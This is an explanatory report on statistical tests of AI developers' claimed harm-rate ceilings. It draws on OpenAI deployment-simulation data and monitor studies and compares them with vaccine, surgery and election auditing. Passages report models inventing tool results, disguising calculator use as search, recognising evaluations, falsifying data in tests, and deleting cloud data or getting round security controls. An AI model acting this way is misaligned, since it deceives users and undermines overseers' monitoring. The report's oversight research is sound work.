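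Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, their method, WATCH, took 116 to 190 labelled observations on average to raise an alarm. The test from Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues describe WATCH as more than three times as fast, but the two methods test different claims. WATCH can raise an alarm as soon as the errors look unusual. The other test has to show that the average error rate is too high, which takes longer when a good record before the change keeps that average low.

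The gap shrank when both methods ran as change detectors, which keep starting new tests, with an average of at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm. WATCH then took 102 to 156 observations to detect the change, and the other method took 111 to 193. So most of the original gap probably came from the good record.

WATCH's guarantee also assumes that new observations don't depend on the order of earlier values, though they may depend on the values themselves. The researchers added this assumption in a correction. Chatbot users respond to the latest reply, so a stream of conversations could easily violate it.

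The table compares the four methods. The sizes of the changes and the false-alarm limits differed, so the delays cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Study | Null hypothesis | Correct labels | Delay after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Average error rate at most the old rate plus a tolerance | 1 per step | about 300 steps |
| Dubey and Huo | Miss rate at most a certified ceiling at every query | 1 per query | up to 4,500 queries |
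| Prinster and colleagues | Errors as expected for the new mix of inputs | 1 per observation | 116–190 observations |
| Leong | Scores distributed as at the start | none | about 40 prompts |

Only the first two methods test for a harmful rise. Dubey and Huo showed the difference by altering their system's scores in three ways that left every miss unchanged. Their own test raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs, and a standard monitor for changes in the scores did so in 14–97%. Both monitors worked correctly, since the scores had changed but the misses had not. A tester checking a claimed ceiling can still respond to a label-free alarm by collecting more labels, but cannot treat the alarm as evidence that the developer's claim is false.

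### Judging one output or one run

Other sequential tests decide whether to stop a single output while the model is still producing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that read a score after each step of a solution, turn of a conversation or fragment of text. The score comes from a verifier, another model that estimates whether the output is correct or safe. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) did the same for AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions.

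The null hypothesis in these studies is that a given output is safe, or that a given run will end correctly, so a 5% false-alarm limit means the monitor wrongly stops at most 5% of good outputs. On a service with a million replies a day, that could be 50,000 replies, although the invented developer's model produces only about 300 harmful ones. A test of a claimed ceiling on the harmful-output rate, with the same 5% limit, has at most a 5% chance of ever falsely accusing the developer over the product's whole life.

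A monitor that checks single outputs also doesn't show whether the harm rate exceeds a ceiling. It could catch nine in ten harmful replies from a model whose harm rate is three times the ceiling. If the monitor blocks what it catches, fewer harmful replies reach users, so a developer has to specify whether its claimed rate counts outputs before or after blocking.

E-valuator uses past runs to estimate how much more likely the sequence of scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and stops the run when this ratio passes a threshold. If the ratio were exact, it would behave like a bettor's wealth and the threshold could be 1/α. Since it is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using other successful runs. A few hundred labelled runs were enough in their experiments.

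### Do simple thresholds do as well?

Schirmer and colleagues compared e-valuator with a much simpler rule that stops an output the first time its score falls below a fixed threshold. They used labelled examples to set the threshold so that few safe outputs would ever cross it, and concluded that the simple rule was competitive.

The results were mixed. On mathematics problems, the more cautious version of the simple rule caught about as many wrong answers as e-valuator with a calibrated threshold. E-valuator caught more harmful conversations in a set of attacks on a chatbot, while the simple rule caught more harmful replies in FineHarm, a set of single replies. The choice of verifier mattered a great deal. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful replies in FineHarm with a verifier trained for that data, but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations with a general-purpose verifier.

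The simple rule also raised its alarms earlier. But the researchers averaged the delay only over the bad outputs each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches extra, difficult cases late will seem slower.

Sadhuka and colleagues found a large advantage for e-valuator instead. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, they allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs, while a calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught 36%. But the threshold used much less of the false-alarm allowance, stopping 12% of successful runs compared with e-valuator's 31%. The verifier in that experiment was a language model that wrote its probability as text. If it tended to write round numbers, many runs would share the same lowest score and no threshold could separate them. This may explain part of the conflict with the other study,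 whose verifiers produced finely graded probabilities.

A simple threshold can work for single outputs because a tester has many complete past outputs. The tester uses the lowest score in each one, which accounts for repeated checks without special theory. A deployed product has only one history, and it is unfinished, so a tester who monitors its harm rate has to choose a time limit or simulate the future.

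Classical change detectors can raise many more false alarms when they run past the time limit used to set their thresholds. Dubey and Huo set the thresholds so that at most 5% of runs would raise a false alarm within 5,000 queries. By 20,000 queries, 19–27% of runs had raised one, compared with 3.6% for the betting test. However, the classical detectors detected the small rise to 12.3% in over 90% of runs, although Dubey and Huo had configured them with the new rate in advance.

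Simple thresholds also detected changes faster in Leong's comparison. An earlier version of the study reported that a betting test was better at detecting weak changes, but this advantage disappeared once both methods used the same 500 reference scores. With those scores, the threshold method needed an average of 27.5 prompts to detect the change across 120 streams, and the betting test needed 35.7. When only 30% of the later prompts came from the new source, the figures were 72 and 123.

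So simple thresholds can be at least as fast as betting tests in the conditions for which the tester calibrated them. Their false-alarm limit fails when the stream runs longer than planned. If harmless traffic changes, a betting test of the wrong claim also fails, because its guarantee covers repeated looks but not a mistaken reference value. In Leong's simulations, the betting test raised false alarms in at most 0.8% of streams when it used the true average score, but in up to 4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 scores, which a test of a stated ceiling doesn't need.

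### What artificial shifts leave out

When researchers create a shift artificially, they know when it starts and often know the correct labels, which is rarely true of real traffic. They can therefore count false alarms, measure detection delays and compare methods on identical data. Failures are also informative, because a monitor that misses a large, sudden change in a clean stream is unlikely to find a small, gradual one in real traffic.

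Success is harder to generalize, partly because a monitor may react to something the researchers didn't intend. When Leong asked a language model to paraphrase harmful prompts, about 14–20% of the supposed paraphrases were refusals in a manual check. In another set, Leong hid harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software cut every text off after 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless text for 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised alarms on these streams, so it had mostly detected the harmless surrounding text.

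The changes were also large. Leong's main streams went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones in a single step, and Zhang and colleagues switched to questions that a stronger model had failed. In one of Leong's simulations, the threshold method detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of prompts came from the new source. A classical CUSUM chart did so at 4%, after about 930 prompts, but the simulation started the chart exactly when the change began. The invented developer's excess is 0.02% of replies, 200 times smaller than that 4%.

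False-alarm rates may transfer even less well than delays. Most of the unchanged streams were random draws from a fixed pool, so they lacked the variation caused by weekends, school holidays, news events and users who return with the same problem. This variation could set off a monitor that reacts to any change, even if the harm rate stays below its ceiling.

Researchers could test under more realistic conditions by replaying a chatbot's logs in their original order and adding a known number of harmful outputs, starting on a chosen date. The traffic would keep its natural cycles, and the researchers would still know when the rate rose and by how much. They would need access to private logs and enough labels to know how many harmful outputs the logs already contained.

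## What data from deployed chatbots show

OpenAI holds logs of the kind such an experiment would need, and has replayed them for a different purpose, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. Williams and colleagues call this method *deployment simulation* and compare its forecasts with what the models later did in ChatGPT. The study measures rare misbehaviour in real traffic, and one forecast was wrong by enough to make a good test case, although OpenAI did not present the forecasts as ceilings.

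### Old conversations, new replies

The researchers take random conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks these replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader uses the same instructions to check a sample of real replies.

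The study covers about 1.3 million real conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4. The 20 categories include disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a final set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

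Replayed conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar replay of internal coding tasks, in which 9.6% of the newer model's runs contained reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from several models.

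The sample has large gaps. Besides the exclusions listed at the start, such as temporary chats and enterprise customers, Williams and colleagues left out OpenAI's own employees and all traffic from Codex, its coding agent. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of each model. The rates therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations and are weak evidence about agents that edit files or send messages.

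### How good were the forecasts?

Across 60 category-model pairs, the forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

A high correlation is easy to achieve here because the categories differ so much in frequency. For GPT-5.4, the measured rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 turns (a turn is one reply), so any method that can tell common faults from rare ones will score well. The published GPT-5.4 figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2.

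Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple assumption. It did so in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how surprising the real counts were under each forecast, was no better (p = 0.66). The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools, where it forecast 198 per 100,000; the real rate was 207 and the old rate was 65. Differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. Because the score depended so heavily on three categories, the test could easily have missed a real advantage, and the result is weak evidence in either direction.

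The researchers first calculated a p-value of 0.20, but they had miscopied the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error made the result less favorable to their method.

The simulation was more useful for predicting the direction of large changes. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate was also closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't use this difference directly because it doesn't know before release which rates will change this much.

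### Rates that move without a new model

A forecast for a model's first weeks may not hold for its whole deployment. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the typical category varied more within one deployment than between adjacent ones. The most variable quarter of categories varied more between deployments, so the biggest jumps tended to come with new models. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, whose data cover only two weeks, and OpenAI also changed the system prompt during the period studied.

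A developer that sets a ceiling using two weeks of data should therefore expect the rate to drift, and a tester should hold back some betting money for a later rise or run a change detector. Drift also affects which conversations to replay. The researchers sampled theirs from a long period for broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

### Testing a forecast as if it were a ceiling

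In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This minor fault first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues' simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

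Suppose OpenAI had promised that the rate would be at most 1.7 per 100,000. A bettor who correctly guessed that it was 35.2 would multiply their wealth by 20.7 at each case and lose 0.034% of it at each clean turn. One case would raise their wealth past 20 times its starting value only if it came within about the first hundred turns, before the small losses used up the surplus. Two cases would be enough if the second came within about 9,100 turns. About 80% of runs end at the second case, and the average run lasts about 6,200 turns.

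The growth formula alone gives 4,100 turns, because it ignores the final jump past the threshold.

A real bettor would not know the rate of 35.2. The table shows the average number of turns for several other ways of betting. These averages include the final jump past the threshold.

| What the bettor stakes on | Average turns to reject 1.7 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| The true rate, 35.2 per 100,000 | 6,200 |
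| The previous model's rate, 11.0 per 100,000 | 6,300 |
| Four equal accounts, at 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 times the ceiling | 7,900 |
| Three times the ceiling, 5.1 per 100,000 | 9,700 |

When the breach is this large, the accuracy of the guess matters little. Betting on GPT-5.2's rate, which was available before the release, does almost as well as betting on the true rate. The dangerous mistake is again to guess far too high, since anyone who bet on a rate above about 160 per 100,000 would lose money in the long run.

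The one unfair step in this example is picking the worst of 20 forecasts after the results are known. A tester who planned from the start to check all 20 as ceilings, with a 5% chance of any false alarm, would need a wealth of 400 for each. The average number of turns needed for calculator hacking then rises to about 10,000, still a small fraction of the 700,000 that OpenAI sampled.

Grader errors matter less here than usual because the forecast and the measured rate both refer to the share of replies that the same grader flags. A promise about the true rate of calculator hacking, rather than the flagged rate, would need the corrections described earlier.

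Smaller forecast errors take longer to detect, but the size of the error isn't the only factor. In the next table, five of the forecasts serve as upper limits, the bettor knows the true rate, and the final jump is left out.

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Measured per 100,000 | Turns to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2,900 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 4,100 |
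| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 37,000 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 119,000 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 179,000 |

Fabricated facts occurred at only two and a half times the forecast rate, but they are so common that evidence against the forecast builds up faster than it does for calculator hacking. Extremist content exceeded its forecast by a larger factor, but gathering as much evidence takes about 40 times as many turns as it does for fabricated facts.

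Of the 20 measured rates, 12 were above the forecast. A best guess should be too low about half the time, so a developer needs to add a margin to a forecast before claiming it as a ceiling. Ceilings at four times each forecast would have held in every category except calculator hacking, though nobody could have known in advance that four was the right factor. A betting test would have rejected the calculator hacking ceiling after about 10,000 turns.

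### Public conversations as a substitute

These forecasts depend on private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could get similar forecasts from WildChat, the public collection of chats. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of its conversations, then compared the rates in 19 categories with the rates in production.

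The correlation on WildChat was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). An outsider who measured 3 in 10,000 on WildChat could therefore conclude only that the production rate was probably between about 0.3 and 33 in 10,000. Only a WildChat rate above about 11 in 10,000 would cast serious doubt on a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, so a measurement of 3 in 10,000 would not seriously challenge the invented developer's claim.

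The errors were far larger, by a factor of about 37, in six categories that depend on tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. The dataset still reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in production, even though people wrote those conversations before the behavior existed.

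Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made predictions for concealed uncertainty about three times worse. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's full set of safeguards, which an auditor using the API may not get.

WildChat is better suited to comparing models than to checking ceilings. Within a category, the models' ranking on WildChat agreed moderately well with their ranking in production (average rank correlation 0.57). Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 prompts each, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that this judge may have favoured its own company's models, although a different OpenAI judge gave almost the same order.

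A developer could avoid the problem of prediction by stating a ceiling on the rate of harmful replies to the public conversations. Anyone could then test the claim without asking for permission, by drawing WildChat conversations at random, collecting new replies and running the betting test. If the ceiling were 1 in 10,000 and the true rate were three times that, the test would expose the excess after about 26,000 replies. However, the claim would cover only conversations that are two to three years out of date, and the developer could train its model on them.

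### Reports from users

Outsiders can also collect complaints, but complaints alone can't give a harmful-output rate, because they don't show how many replies the chatbot gave or how many harmful ones went unreported. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses complaints to test whether one group of people files a larger share of them than its share of all users. The test runs sequentially as complaints come in.

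Suppose a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its members file at most b times as many reports per harm as the average user. Then the group's rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. The value of b is an assumption that can't be confirmed from the reports.

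Dai and colleagues tried the method on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, and it identified groups already known to suffer more harm. For chatbots, the group could be everyone who uses a new version. Suppose the new version handles 20% of conversations but draws half of the reports. If its users report at most 1.25 times as readily as others, its harm rate is at least twice the average. A betting test would need about 21 reports to show that the new version's share of reports is above 25%, which would mean it is worse than average. The main threat to this conclusion is publicity, because if a newspaper writes about the new version, its users may start to report far more readily than the 1.25 limit assumes.

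This comparison cannot show whether harm rates are below a ceiling, because every version could be above it or below it. Calculating an absolute rate from reports requires knowing how often harmed people report and how often unharmed people do. Dai and colleagues note that nobody can estimate these rates from the reports alone.

Confirmed user reports do, however, set a minimum on the number of harmful replies. On a service with a million replies a day, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 allows about 100 harmful replies daily. If reviewers confirmed well over 100 different ones every day, the claim would be false whatever the reporting rate. But the hypothetical developer's service produces about 300 a day, so users would have to report more than a third of them. If users reported one in fifty, reviewers would see six a day, too few to show whether the ceiling had been exceeded.

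### Which published rates could someone test?

The GPT-5.4 figures come closest to a testable claim because they are fully specified, as explained at the start. Besides the logs, an outsider would still lack the grader's instructions, because Williams and colleagues publish only a short description of each category.

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 are much less useful for this purpose. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.03% of messages suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Like the psychosis figures quoted at the start, these describe users, not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic, but gave no absolute rate in production before or after. Nobody can derive a ceiling from the reduction alone, because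 a 65% reduction could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

The GPT-6 Astra system card is more exact because it gives both a count and a denominator, so readers can calculate the uncertainty. In a replay of internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or getting round a security control, 34 times in 54,218 tasks. That is a rate of 0.063%, with a 95% interval of about 0.043% to 0.088%. The monitor flagged the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times on the same tasks. A tester could use later logs of the same kind to check whether the rate stays below 0.09%. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff and another model simulated the tools, and OpenAI warns that the results don't directly measure safety for outside customers. The card also gives error rates on difficult prompts taken from real traffic, but states that they are "not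 representative of average production traffic".

An earlier figure for real internal use is too vague to test. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in "tens of millions" of coding sessions over five months. The rate is 5 per 100,000 sessions if that means 20 million sessions, but about 1.1 if it means 90 million. Many of the alerts also came from deliberate attempts to set off the monitor.

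### When is a stated rate binding?

A developer does not break a promise by missing its own forecast, so its stated rate is binding only if a law imposes consequences when that rate is false.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it is the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and it requires their developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a company carries out its own framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

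Most harm rates seem to fall outside that ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill defines catastrophic risk as involving, for example, the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The ban would hardly cover a false statement about the rate of harassment or bad medical advice. It might apply if the developer had written a ceiling on that rate into its safety framework and then wrongly reported staying under it, but that reading is untested.

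SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Mayer Brown (2025) lists what a notification must contain: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list doesn't include the amount of traffic in which the incident occurred, so a regulator, like someone collecting complaints, would lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

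At least once, a state has used ordinary consumer law to challenge an AI developer's claimed error rate. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software drafts clinical notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general investigated and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Rangel (2024) explains in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the company denied misrepresenting anything but agreed to a settlement that runs through 2029. The company must clearly disclose its metrics and any harms it knows of, and must not make unsubstantiated statements about accuracy.

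The settlement did not establish the true error rate, though the data to estimate it probably existed. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, among which its claimed rate would allow about 54 severe errors. Supporting the claim would require clinicians to grade about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error. Refuting it could take far fewer. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a bettor who suspected that rate would need about 1,200 summaries on average, and one severe error would usually be enough to refute the claim. If the true rate were 3 in 100,000, refuting the claim would take about 260,000 summaries.

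This gives a regulator a practical reason to demand substantiation from the company, since the burden of proof decides who pays for the grading.

### Who can see the logs?

Sheahan and Carroll confirm that outside evaluators generally can't see production conversations. But Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

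The GPT-6 Astra card describes outside evaluators' access to the model, but not to its users' conversations. The UK's AI Security Institute placed the model in simulated companies and simulated security tests. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with the model and could see its reasoning for two of them. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo found that the model often mentioned being evaluated, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The counts would be enough to test a claimed maximum rate of falsification on that task, but users never give the model that task.

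None of these studies is an outsider's sequential test of a developer's production data. Williams and colleagues had production data but work for OpenAI, the developer, and they analyzed the data only once, at the end of a fixed window. Sheahan and Carroll also work for OpenAI, which let them check the WildChat forecasts against real rates. Dai and colleagues are outsiders who ran sequential tests, but not on chatbots.

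An outside evaluator would need much less access than the size of these datasets suggests. For the calculator-hacking example, about 6,000 randomly chosen turns would have been enough on average. The evaluator could run the grader on the company's own computers and take away only the number of turns and flags. People would have to read only the flagged replies, typically two. Ensuring that the sample is random is harder, because a company that chooses the turns can leave out the bad ones. The evaluator therefore needs a way to verify that the sample comes from the complete log. The company could commit to a numbered list of all turns, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, before the evaluator picks the numbers. The evaluator would still have to check the list against an independent record of traffic, such as conversations its own staff had held with the chatbot under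 ordinary accounts.

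## Records from vaccine safety, surgery and elections

Researchers outside AI have run sequential tests on live records since 2005. The longest-running example is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several large health plans monitor new vaccines in a population of about nine million people. Every week, they check whether vaccinated patients develop certain illnesses more often than expected.

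### A test that needs no guess

The project began with Wald's likelihood-ratio test, which requires a guess at how much a vaccine raises the risk. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that the researchers tested a new childhood vaccine for both a 20% increase in risk and a doubling, and reached opposite conclusions. If the true increase is 20%, a test for a doubling will favour the hypothesis of no increase, just as a bettor who overestimates a chatbot's harm rate loses money.

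Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved this with the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. Let c be the number of illnesses so far and μ the number expected if the vaccine adds no risk. Whenever c is above μ, the tester calculates

c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The test statistic is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for whichever rate fits the data best. Nobody could have bet on that rate in advance, so the ratio isn't a real bettor's wealth, and a threshold of 20 doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The tester has to choose an end point for surveillance and calculate the threshold from it. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact thresholds. If surveillance ends when the expected count reaches 20, the ratio must reach about 38 to signal a problem, and 20 illnesses where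 10 were expected are just enough to do that. If surveillance ends at an expected count of 1,000, the ratio must reach about 76.

For the invented developer, an expected count of 20 corresponds to 200,000 replies. Within that limit, MaxSPRT would almost always reject the claimed ceiling, after about 27,000 replies on average. The bettor who guessed the true rate correctly needed 26,000, so MaxSPRT needs only slightly more replies and doesn't require a guess. But if the true rate were 1.5 in 10,000, the test would reach the 200,000-reply limit without rejecting the ceiling 55% of the time.

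In this example, a single harmful reply among the first 98 would be enough to raise an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring at least three to six events before an alarm, which allows a lower threshold. With a doubled rate and the same end point, requiring three events raises the power from 92% to 94% and makes the average alarm slightly earlier. It also prevents one mislabelled reply from causing an alarm by itself.

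### From an alarm to a change in policy

In 2005 US regulators licensed MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox), as an alternative to separate MMR and varicella injections on the same day. In 2006 the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines said it preferred the combined version. From 2007, the Datalink's researchers compared the total number of seizures among one-year-olds in the 42 days after MMRV each week with the number expected from earlier MMR records.

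*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports that the alarm was based on about 43,000 doses up to August 2007. The excess seizures were febrile, meaning they accompany a fever, and occurred 7 to 10 days after vaccination, when the risk was about double. The researchers told the committee in February 2008, and it dropped its preference for the combination vaccine.

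Counting continued until October 2008, and by then 83,107 children in the study had received MMRV. In days 7 to 10 after vaccination, their seizure risk was 1.98 times that of the 376,354 children who had received separate injections (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). The unadjusted rates were about 9 seizures per 10,000 doses for MMRV and 5 for separate injections. After adjustment, MMRV caused one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses. A sequential test can therefore find an excess of a few in 10,000 in real records, which is close to the invented developer's excess.

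The researchers also checked for other explanations for the difference. Analysts who did not know which vaccine each child had received read the medical charts for 451 of the 491 seizures and confirmed 87% as febrile. The confirmed share was about the same for both vaccines, so miscoding was an unlikely explanation. The researchers then compared the timing of seizures in the months after vaccination, which cancels out lasting differences between the two groups of children, and estimated a relative risk of 1.92.

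The 42-day count probably delayed the alarm, because it mixed four risky days with 38 ordinary ones. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, a MaxSPRT limited to days 7 to 10 would have needed about 15,000 doses on average to detect a doubling. A tester who counts all of a chatbot's harmful replies together has the same problem if only one kind of harm has increased.

### Why most alarms were false

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports ten alarms in three years of monitoring five vaccines. Nine proved false, and the MMRV alarm was the exception. The project monitored five to seven outcomes per vaccine, or 25 to 35 in all. If each test had a 5% false-alarm limit, chance alone should have produced no more than one or two false alarms.

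Most of the others must have had a different cause. Yih and colleagues list imprecise background rates, changes in the true incidence or in how doctors coded illnesses, unsuitable comparison groups and errors in the records. Davis gives an example from the project's trial runs on old data. An older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over time. The result reversed once the researchers controlled for that trend.

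Like a betting test, MaxSPRT protects against false alarms from repeated looks at the data, but not against errors caused by a wrong expected count. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* adds a separate calibration for systematic error. One source of such error is confounding, where other differences between the groups could explain the result. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems for monitoring vaccines in near real time and found that only 75% of the studies dealt with confounding.

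Changes in recording, such as a switch to a stricter grader, can mislead a tester even though nobody has to estimate the developer's claimed ceiling from old records. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods also assume that data already used in a test stay fixed. Regrading old conversations halfway through a test, or deleting some at users' request, would break that assumption.

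The Datalink also relies on records that the vaccine's manufacturer doesn't control. The health plans keep patients' data behind their own firewalls, run code sent by a coordinating centre, and return only the minimum needed for the study. Running a grader on an AI company's own computers would work much like this, except that the company would be returning the counts used to test its own claim.

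### Adjusting for patients' risk

In surgery, a fixed expected death rate can be unfair, because a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will have more deaths. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a version of Wald's test that gives each patient a separate baseline. Let p be a patient's predicted probability of death, and suppose the tester suspects that the odds of death are twice what p implies. A death then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2/(1 + p), and a survival multiplies it by 1/(1 + p).

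A patient's death nearly doubles the ratio if the patient's risk was 2%, but raises it by only about half if the risk was 30%. Without this adjustment for risk, a competent surgeon could fail the test. If the test assumes a 5% death rate but the surgeon's patients have a 10% risk, the ratio reaches 20 after about 150 operations on average.

*Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* covers 3,983 operations at one heart unit. Of the patients, 7.0% died, which was 26% below the rate that a standard risk score predicted. The mix of patients varied significantly from year to year, but the annual death rates did not after adjustment for risk. The unit may have been unusually good, or the score may have been too pessimistic. In the second case, the unit's death rate could have risen by a third before reaching the predicted level.

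Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied their test to two notorious cases. One was the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies died after heart surgery. Using data from 1984 to 1995, they found that the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. This suggests that detecting the problem required a national figure to compare with the hospital's own records.

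Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who is believed to have murdered 215 patients. A sequential test of deaths among his patients aged 65 and over would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group. The choice of baseline therefore shifted the alarm by twelve years, far more than any refinement of the test could. A team of London heart surgeons showed no significant deviation in the same kind of analysis.

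These were reconstructions of known disasters, so they cannot show how many innocent doctors such a system would flag. A later pilot study, described in the press report *Shipman repeat*, gives some idea. It covered 1,009 family doctors, including Shipman, between 1993 and 1999, and 33 of them crossed the alarm threshold. The researchers thought that most of the extra alarms were due to poor data and to factors such as how many patients lived in nursing homes or hospices. Risk adjustment can correct for such factors only if it includes them.

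The equivalent for a chatbot would be an expected harm rate for each kind of request. Medical statisticians can estimate a patient's risk from the results of many hospitals, but AI developers don't pool their logs, so a developer would have to use its own earlier models as the baseline. If those models were unsafe on medical questions, the adjustment would treat the same fault in the new model as expected. Setting a separate maximum harm rate for each use in advance avoids this problem. Deaths are also easier to count than harmful outputs, because reviewers rarely disagree about whether a patient has died.

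### Elections put the burden on the announced result

A *risk-limiting audit* of an election starts from the null hypothesis that the announced winner did not win. Officials draw paper ballots at random until the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit, such as 5%, is the highest probability that the audit confirms a wrong result.

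Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, carry out such audits by betting. Suppose Alice has reportedly beaten Bob. A ballot X counts as 1 if it is for Alice, 0 if it is for Bob and 1/2 if it is invalid, so Alice won only if the average over all N ballots is above 1/2. Each ballot multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(X − C), where C is the average that the remaining ballots would have in a tie. If n ballots with a total of S have already come out, then

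C = (N/2 − S) / (N − n)

If 540 of the first 1,000 ballots are for Alice in an election with 10,000 ballots, C falls to 0.4956, because a tie would then require slightly more than half of the remaining ballots to be for Bob. Adjusting C keeps the odds fair as fewer ballots remain.

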